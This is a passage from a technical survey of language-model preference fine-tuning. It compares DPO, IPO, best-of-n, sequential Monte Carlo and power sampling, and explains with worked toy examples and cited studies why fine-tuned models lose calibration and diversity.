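The toy target for β = 1 matches the formula. D's probability is 0.18, up from 0.05 in the reference model, which is a log ratio of 1.26. A's is 0.24, down from 0.50, which is a log ratio of −0.74. The log ratios differ by 2, so the formula predicts an 88 percent preference for D over A, which is correct for a reward gap of 2. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a difference of 10 nats between the log ratios gives σ(1), or 73 percent. That difference multiplies the reference model's odds between the two replies by about 22,000, but it averages only 0.05 nats per token over a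 200-token reply.

As with the reward model, the gradient weights each comparison by the predicted probability of the opposite choice, here multiplied by β. At β = 0.1, that weight is β/2 for every pair at the start of training and falls to 0.27β once the difference reaches 10 nats. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" first compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, even against PPO trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same objective, so those PPO runs must have fallen short of their optimum. In a second test, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred the summaries to human-written ones about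 61 percent of the time for DPO and 57 percent for PPO. When the same two policies summarised news articles, the figures were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO.

### Where the equivalence fails

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences perfectly, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy can represent the target, and both optimisations run to convergence. With limited data, two problems appear.

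The first is that the probability of the preferred reply can fall. Suppose the only comparison on the toy prompt is one in which B beat C. If C's probability drops by a factor of 100 and B's by a factor of 10, the loss goes down, because it depends only on the difference between the log ratios. B then has a probability of 0.03 and C of 0.0015, and the rest goes to replies that nobody compared. If A stays at 0.50, D rises from 0.05 to 0.47. The penalty in RLHF averages over whatever the policy writes, so it would be 0.97β for this change. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues more generally that there are almost always too few comparisons to single out one optimal policy, so the KL term fails. In a real network the two replies also share parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected reply can also lower that of a similar preferred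 one.

One-sided labels cause the other problem. If every annotator prefers y_w, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and the optimal policy gives y_l zero probability. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this is true for any penalty strength β, so increasing β does not help. A small sample of labels can be unanimous even when annotators overall disagree. If 80 percent of annotators prefer a reply, three chosen at random will all prefer it 51 percent of the time.

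RLHF would have the same problem if developers fitted the reward model perfectly. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits. It gives the two replies a finite difference in reward, perhaps 3 instead of infinity, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection, though stopping training early restores some of it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for replies that the reference model rarely produces.

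### A bounded alternative

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble with one-sided labels to the logarithm of the odds, which DPO and RLHF both implicitly maximise and which has no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself. A reply's reward is then its average win rate against rival replies, which always lies between 0 and 1. If h is the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected replies, the loss for one comparison, in the form given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), is

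(βh − 1/2)²

Training on a comparison therefore moves h towards 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1, and lowers h if it is above that value. The table shows the value h approaches under each loss when annotators compare one pair many times.

| Share preferring reply 1 | h under DPO, β = 0.1 | h under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

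IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but its target depends on which replies are compared, since a mediocre reply has a high win rate against bad ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the optimal policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and the distribution from which the competing replies are drawn. Developers who collect comparisons of replies from a different model therefore get a different optimum, even if people's preferences stay the same. IPO also constrains only the ratio of the two replies' probabilities, so the preferred reply can still become less likely. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with only a handful of possible actions, which illustrate the theory but provide little evidence about large models.

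### Why reinforcement learning can still win

By 2025, several studies had found that offline methods, which train on a fixed set of preference comparisons, did worse than online methods, which also train on fresh samples from the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling because all the information about people's preferences is in the comparisons. A reward model can only lose some of that information, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that if reward models and policies can express the same functions, offline and online methods have the same optimum.

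They then trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods so that any difference could not come from the optimiser. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried. Neither version used a policy gradient, so the advantage came from the learned reward and the fresh samples.

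Swamy and colleagues found that nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely helped, which counts against the explanation that extra samples make optimisation easier. Both versions had the same penalty, so weaker regularisation cannot be the whole reason. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from few comparisons, and the second stage then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple judges. DPO has to learn the policy directly, and its token scores act as soft values, which are harder to learn than a score for a finished reply.

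If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the online version gained about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was overlap with one particular human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary. Both results fit this prediction, but shortening the summaries or changing the reward affects more than the relative difficulty of judging. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

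### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies from the reference model, needs a reward model but no training of the policy.

To find how far this moves the distribution, rank all possible replies by reward and let u be the share of the reference model's probability that lies below a given reply. If no single reply has much probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. The best of n samples has density n u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

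KL(best-of-n || π_ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Researchers used this formula for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, the true KL can never exceed ln 2 = 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

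The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely reply is much less than one, which makes drawing the same reply twice rare. This usually holds for long replies. Beirami and colleagues found that for questions with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was far too high once n reached about 20. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-n look worse than it is.

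### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

On the toy prompt, best-of-4 has a KL of 0.50 from the reference model. The table compares it with the target that has the same KL.

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Target, β = 0.637 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.17 |

The rewards are close, but the distributions differ. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the replies, so it favours D over B just as strongly whether D is much better or only slightly better.

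If the goal is win rate against the reference model, only the ranking of replies matters, and best-of-n does even better. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is at most n/(n + 1), because the reference model's single reply has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all the draws. When every reply is improbable, best-of-4 reaches this limit of 80.0 percent, and no policy with the same KL divergence, 0.64, can win more than 80.4 percent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that, among methods that only sample and score replies, best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward but optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

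Another simple method is to keep sampling until a reply clears a reward threshold. If a share w of replies clears it, this takes 1/w draws on average, the KL is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At a KL of 0.64, it wins 74 percent of the time, less often than best-of-4 at the same KL. But with four draws on average it wins 87.5 percent of the time, more often than best-of-4, so it is the better choice for someone who cares about computation but not distance from the reference model.

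With right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-n matches the target exactly for some β. It returns a correct reply whenever at least one of the n samples is correct, which leaves the relative probabilities of the correct replies unchanged, as the target does. If the reference model is right with probability c, best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1 − c)^n. For example, if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, best-of-22 is right 90 percent of the time and has the same distribution as the target for β = 0.23.

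For graded rewards without ties, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which best-of-n matches the target. There must be a highest possible reward, and replies' shortfalls from it must follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is m, best-of-n is the target for β = m/(n − 1). Few reward models will meet this condition precisely, but the two distributions are often close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared them for random rewards and probabilities at equal KL budgets. With more than 1,000 possible replies, the KL divergence between them stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000.

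That paper also proves that the two methods become equivalent for long texts whose tokens are independent, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to texts in which each token depends on a limited context. The methods are equivalent only in the sense that the divergence per token goes to zero, and n has to grow exponentially with the length. A budget of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens requires n = e^10, or about 22,000.

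### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n approaches the target for any reward as n grows if the program picks one of the n replies at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of keeping the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds how far the result is from the target for a finite n. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. It takes roughly e^KL draws, because a typical reply from the target is about e^KL times as probable under the target as under the reference model. A divergence of ten nats again means about 22,000 draws.

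Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by judging replies before they are complete. The program writes many replies in parallel. It periodically gives each partial reply a weight and draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy promising beginnings and drop poor ones. The ideal weights come from exp(V(s)/β), where V is the soft value of the partial reply s. In the earlier example, the reference model starts with X 60 percent of the time and with Y 40 percent, and the soft values at β = 1 are 1 for X and 1.07 for Y. Of 100 partial replies, about 60 start with X and get weight 2.72, and about 40 start with Y and get weight 2.91. After resampling, 42 percent start with Y on average, as in the target.

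The soft values of real partial replies are unknown, so a network has to learn to estimate them. Its estimates are the "twists" in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. Inaccurate twists increase the number of parallel replies the method needs, but do not change what it converges to.

Sampling of this kind can also help during training. Reinforcement learning stops reducing the probability of harmful replies once the policy rarely samples them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, reverse the sign of the reward, which gives a target made up of the policy's worst replies. They train a second model towards that target with forward KL, so that it covers many kinds of bad reply, and then lower the policy's probability of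 writing the replies this model samples. In a test with two-token outputs, where they could compute probabilities exactly, standard methods reduced the probability of offensive words quickly and then stalled. Their method reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward, but each training step takes about twice the computation.

### Sampling from a power of the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also use no reward model. Their target is the base model's distribution over whole texts, raised to a power α and rescaled. This is the RLHF target for a reward equal to the text's own log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1), so their choice of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The idea comes from evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on replies that are already probable under the base model.

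Sampling each token at temperature 1/α does not give the power distribution. Suppose a text starts with X with probability 0.4 or Y with probability 0.6. X has one possible continuation and Y has three equally likely ones, so the four possible texts have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution squares these probabilities, which gives X a weight of 0.16 and Y a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so 57 percent of samples start with X. Sampling each token at temperature 1/2 instead squares the first token's probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, so only 31 percent of samples start with X. The power distribution gives more weight to a first token that leads to one very probable text than to one that leads to many less probable texts.

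To sample from it, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program picks a random position in the draft y and rewrites everything after it, which gives a new draft y′. It accepts y′ with probability

min( 1, p(y′)^α q(y | y′) / ( p(y)^α q(y′ | y) ) )

where p is the base model and q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y. The normaliser appears above and below the line and cancels. Long drafts would take too many steps to converge, so the program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten attempts at rewriting after each. The proposals come from the base model at temperature 1/4.

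The table gives the percentage of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA) problems solved in one attempt. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
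| Phi-3.5-mini | Base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO in mathematics for the Qwen model and beats it in programming. But low temperature alone, which requires no extra compute, accounts for about three quarters of the Qwen model's gain in mathematics. The 60-point lead over GRPO for Phi in programming is partly due to GRPO having made that model worse than its base.

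In 2026, work on the method focused first on reducing the computation it needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same target with sequential Monte Carlo, which can generate candidates in parallel. It ran 7 to 40 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings and matched or exceeded its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few clustered positions where the next token is very uncertain. Choosing positions uniformly wastes most of the rewriting, so they concentrate it around the uncertain ones.

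Karan and Du's procedure did less well on a harder test. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, again with α = 4 and ten steps per block, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It solved 10.0 percent of the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and slightly less than greedy decoding, which solved 11.1 percent. It solved 13.8 percent of the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 9.6 percent for ordinary sampling and 13.3 percent for greedy decoding, but the four-point gain over ordinary sampling is little more than one problem. The share of replies without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7 to 13 percent.

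Language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a target that favors probable text also favors loops. The blocks in this test could be up to 512 tokens long, so the sampler may also have been further from its target than in the original experiments. But when a base model gets nine in ten problems wrong, its most probable solutions are mostly wrong too, and better sampling from a power of its distribution cannot correct them.

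### What each route costs and assumes

| Route | Extra training | Cost of one reply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The policy, on fixed comparisons | One reply | Comparisons fit Bradley–Terry and cover the replies that matter |
| Best-of-n | A reward model | n replies and n scores | The reward model ranks the reference model's replies correctly |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | A reward model and the twists | Many parallel replies | The twists predict the final reward well |
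| Power sampling | None | About nine replies | Probable texts are good texts |

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for replies averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to reply length if the block size stays the same, so it would be about 88 for replies ten times as long. They also estimate that answering a set of problems this way takes about as much compute as one epoch of GRPO on a set of the same size with eight replies per problem. Power sampling therefore takes less compute than training if the model will answer a few thousand prompts, but more if it will answer millions.

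Sampling methods have the advantage when the reward changes often. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that best-of-n needs only a new reward model when preferences change, while the training methods require retraining the language model. Best-of-n also works on a model that returns only text, whereas power sampling and sequential Monte Carlo need token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not provide. Developers can combine the two approaches by training a policy to imitate the output of best-of-n. Meta did this when fine-tuning Llama 2, so the extra sampling took place during training instead of for every user's prompt.

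## Why fine-tuned models lose diversity and calibration

Fine-tuned models usually give better answers than their base models. But their answers often vary less, and the probabilities the models assign to those answers become a less reliable guide to whether the answers are correct.

### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) checked this on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability the model gave each answer letter. The average gap between the probability and the frequency of correct answers was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after fine-tuning with RLHF. The comparison covers one model and one exam.

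Open questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can be compared. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, although their training scores only single tokens. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, and so did chain-of-thought reasoning. The chain-of-thought result fits their theory that a model is calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a fine-tuned model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of fine-tuning and reasoning.

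The target distribution of RLHF implies a loss of calibration. Suppose the network can't distinguish between the questions in a group, and answer A is right for 70 percent of them and B for the rest. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.7 on every question. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the target gives A odds of (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/β). A's probability rises to 0.78 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, though A is still right only 70 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the share of right answers rises from 58 to about 70 percent, so the RLHF objective favours overconfidence that log loss would penalise.

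### How much replies vary

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and sampled several summaries of each post. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and even summaries of different posts were more similar in style. However, the RLHF models also performed better on inputs unlike the training data.

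Different companies' models also resemble each other. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected open-ended requests from real users and drew 50 replies to each from every model, at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's own replies was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the replies fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. The study didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, and some of the sameness may come from pretraining on much the same web pages.

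One recent experiment found little loss of diversity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a reward model, then tested it on creative questions. The model gave an average of 4.01 functionally different replies before training and 3.96 after GRPO, with a standard error of about 0.25. Variety in word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The measured loss therefore depends on the measure used and on the starting point, since Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training and may have had less variety left to lose.

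### Success in k attempts

For problems with checkable answers, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10 percent of the time, while a fine-tuned model always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned model averages 50 percent and the base model 10 percent. With 64 attempts, the base model averages nearly 100 percent, while the fine-tuned model stays at 50 percent.

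In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR had higher pass@k than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, one base model solved every problem its trained version solved, plus four more. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still say that pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises.

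When k is large, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and, for most of those problems, found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so luck does not explain all of the base models' correct answers.

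Other results point in the opposite direction. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model. It beat its starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, success at large k still fell. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues got mixed results from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 20 passes over the MATH dataset. Training without a penalty gave higher accuracy than training with one on problems similar to the training set, but led to severe collapse on the much harder Apex 2025 problems.

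A fall in pass@k is surprising because, with right-or-wrong rewards, the target distribution has a larger share of right replies than the reference model on every prompt and at every β. Pass@k should therefore rise for every k. Concentrating on one right reply doesn't lower it, because a policy that always writes the same correct solution succeeds at the first attempt. When pass@k falls, the model must have moved probability towards wrong replies on some problems. If this happens on training problems, the model isn't at the target. The objective never constrained the model on new problems, where habits that earned reward elsewhere may fail.

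### A fall in entropy is not always a loss

Many papers track the policy's entropy instead, which is easy to log during training. Huang and colleagues show why it can mislead. If ρ is the share of right replies, H₊ the entropy among right replies and H₋ the entropy among wrong ones, then

H = h(ρ) + ρ H₊ + (1 − ρ) H₋

where h(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) is never more than 0.69 nats. In their runs, H₋ was usually several times as large as H₊, perhaps because there are more ways to be wrong.

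Suppose H₊ is 20 nats and H₋ is 60. Raising accuracy from 30 to 70 percent lowers the total entropy from 48.6 to 32.6 nats, although the correct replies vary as much as before. Comparing total entropies is therefore informative only between models of similar accuracy, and H₊ is the better quantity to track.

### Full support does not prevent collapse

A fine-tuned model can still collapse under a KL penalty, even though the optimum gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce.

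The target can give every reply nonzero probability and still have little diversity. In the earlier toy prompt, the reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2. At β = 0.11, the target gives D 99.9 percent, B 0.07 percent, C 0.03 percent and A about one part in ten million, so only about one reply in a thousand would not be D. The penalty also makes the objective strongly concave, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses to prove that its training method converges to a unique equilibrium, but a unique optimum can still put almost all of its probability on one reply.

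Forward KL in the penalty doesn't rule this out either. Its optimum is β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), with λ above the highest reward. If every other reply earns at least Δ less than the best one, the others' denominators all exceed Δ, so their total probability is at most

β (1 − π_ref(best)) / Δ

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves this bound for strategies, meaning groups of replies that solve a problem in the same way. For the toy prompt, Δ is 1 and the bound is 0.95β, so at β = 0.001 D again gets at least 99.9 percent of the probability.

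### The target itself is concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss of diversity to the target distribution, which is the optimum of the training objective. They argue that people should ask whether this optimum is diverse before asking whether training reaches it. They call a target multimodal if it gives every high-reward reply a high probability, and they find two common ways a target can fail to be multimodal.

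In the first case, two replies are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ slightly. The ratio of their probabilities under the target is then exp(gap/β). A reward gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer one reply 52.5 percent of the time, which is close to indifference. Yet this gap makes the preferred reply about 150 times as likely as the other at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and about 10^43 times as likely at β = 0.001. Reward models always give slightly different scores to equally good replies, so this case must be very common in RLHF.

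The second is the usual case in RLVR, where all right replies earn the same reward and so keep their relative probabilities. A solution that was a thousand times rarer than another under the reference model stays a thousand times rarer at every β. The target keeps whatever variety the reference model had among right replies but fails to create more.

When both reward and reference probability differ, two replies are equally likely at exactly one penalty strength:

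β = (r₂ − r₁) / (ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, two replies had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so they should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many good replies, there is no reason to expect a single β to balance them all, so tuning the penalty is not a reliable way to preserve variety.

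GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes all sampled replies whose reward is at least some threshold and picks as an anchor z the one that the reference model finds most probable. Every other reply above the threshold gets the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

The last term cancels the reference probability in the target, so every good reply gets the same probability as the anchor. If A, B and C are right and D is wrong, A is the anchor. At β = 0.25, the rewards of B and C rise from 1 to 1.13 and 1.30, and the target gives A, B and C about a third each and D less than 0.1 percent.

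For a good reply, subtracting the usual penalty from the new reward leaves a constant minus β ln π_θ(y). The reference model's probability cancels, and the remaining term is a bonus for variety among good replies. This bonus may be risky because it favors making strings of tokens equally likely, rather than ideas, and a long, odd solution that passes the check earns a larger bonus than a plain one.

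In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to write either 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer. With the ordinary divergence penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values and random seeds collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split.

For the creative questions, MARA modified RLOO, an algorithm related to GRPO. The number of different replies rose from 3.88 to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and to 4.62 with a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. A reward model not used in training also scored the replies higher, at 1.45 and 1.60 compared with 1.28. The replies didn't become more varied in meaning. A model that designs drug molecules produced 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 with the standard method, but the MARA molecules fell into 59 structural groups rather than 67. The gains are modest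 and mostly in the number of distinct outputs rather than in how different those outputs are.

The two-number test also fits poorly with the explanation it illustrates. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them at every β. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but a target that keeps some 2s does not predict runs that write only 1s, let alone any that write only 2s. Unless the base model's preference was already extreme, something in training must have moved the policy away from its target.

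*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. When β is small, the penalty counteracts it weakly, because a policy that always gives the same right answer scores almost as well as the optimal policy.

### The network cannot represent the target

Dymetman considers policies that cannot reach their target. His example has five possible outputs, the first three of which are correct. The table compares two imperfect policies with the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on a correct answer.

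| Output | Base model | Filtered model | Close policy | Lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.05 |
| 2 (right) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.409 | 0.05 |
| 3 (right) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.335 | 0.88 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Share right | 0.50 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Distance from filtered model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

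The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The close policy is almost identical to the filtered model, while the lopsided policy is farther from it than the base model is. But the lopsided policy is correct 5 percentage points more often, and the objective is accuracy minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is 0.44 for the close policy and 1.22 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided policy scores higher when 0.05 > 0.78β, or β < 0.064.

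The filtered model would beat both, so the example matters only if the network cannot represent that model. Dymetman argues that it usually cannot. A next-token model can easily memorise one right answer, but spreading probability over all right answers in the correct proportions requires it to coordinate its predictions at every token.

He tests the argument on a model small enough to compute everything exactly. The outputs are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is right if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 strings are right. The policy chooses its last digit based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first digit directly. At β = 0.2, the best policy that gradient ascent found put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 together. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01 this rose to 99.6 percent. The policy found at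 β = 0.01 was about 0.67 from the filtered model, although another policy with the same restriction gets within 0.37.

Misspecification explains the fall from nine right strings to three, but not the fall from three to one. A policy in this model family can only be right every time if its middle digit determines the first, which limits it to at most three strings. A policy that picks a first digit and repeats it twice is always right, and if it keeps the relative proportions of 000, 111 and 222 from the base model, its KL from that model is smaller than that of a policy that only writes 000. The objective is therefore higher for the three-string policy at every β, so the optimiser must have got stuck at a worse solution.

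Dymetman also found that gradient ascent at small β collapsed even when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. There is also a trade-off between variety and accuracy. Among the restricted policies, the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model keeps its variety, but few developers would want it because it was right only 39 percent of the time, barely more than the base model's 35 percent.

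It is unclear how far this carries over to large networks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the concentration it finds under GRPO to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, which occurs only when the policy cannot match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that large models are flexible enough for the direction of the divergence to matter little, so the shape of the target determines how concentrated the policy becomes. The dispute depends on how close a large model could come to its target with perfect optimisation, which nobody has measured.

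### Annotators prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a cause in the data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so *Verbalized Sampling* models the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + constant

where α measures the taste for typical text. Substituting this into the target distribution gives

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β),  γ = 1 + α/β

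Any α above zero makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the reference model as a low temperature applied to whole replies would. If several replies are equally good, as the best jokes or opening lines may be, nothing offsets the sharpening. On the toy prompt with equal true rewards, γ = 2 would act like a temperature of 0.5.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset in which both replies had the same correctness rating, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the helpfulness ratings. They got α = 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07. The annotators therefore clearly preferred more probable text. Part of this preference may be justified, since a correctness rating leaves out fluency and clarity, and probable text is often clearer.

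The size of γ is much less certain. Using α = 0.57 directly gives γ = 1.6 at β = 1 and 6.7 at β = 0.1, and the second value would put 97 percent of the toy prompt's probability on A. But the estimate of α uses log-probabilities per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the per-token values are averages over replies of about 200 tokens, the coefficient on the whole reply's log-probability is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. Then γ is only 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.14 at β = 0.02. These exponents have a far weaker effect than 6.7 would, but 1.14 still has a large effect on long replies, because it increases a difference of 50 nats between two of them to 57.

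The paper is better known for its remedy, which needs no training. The user asks for several replies, say five, with their probabilities, instead of just one reply. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but a request for five typically gets a varied list. So at least some of the lost variety is still in the network, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out.

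### Sampling noise accumulates

The last explanation applies even when the reward, the labels and the network have no flaws. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own replies, with every reply earning a reward of 1. The model's entropy tends to fall even though there is nothing to learn and the average gradient is exactly zero.

An example with two replies shows why. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its entropy is 0.611 nats. One training step raises the gap between their scores by 0.3 if the model samples the first reply, and lowers it by 0.7 if it samples the second. The average change in the gap is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The entropy drops to 0.552 in the first case and rises to 0.690 in the second, so on average it falls to 0.594.

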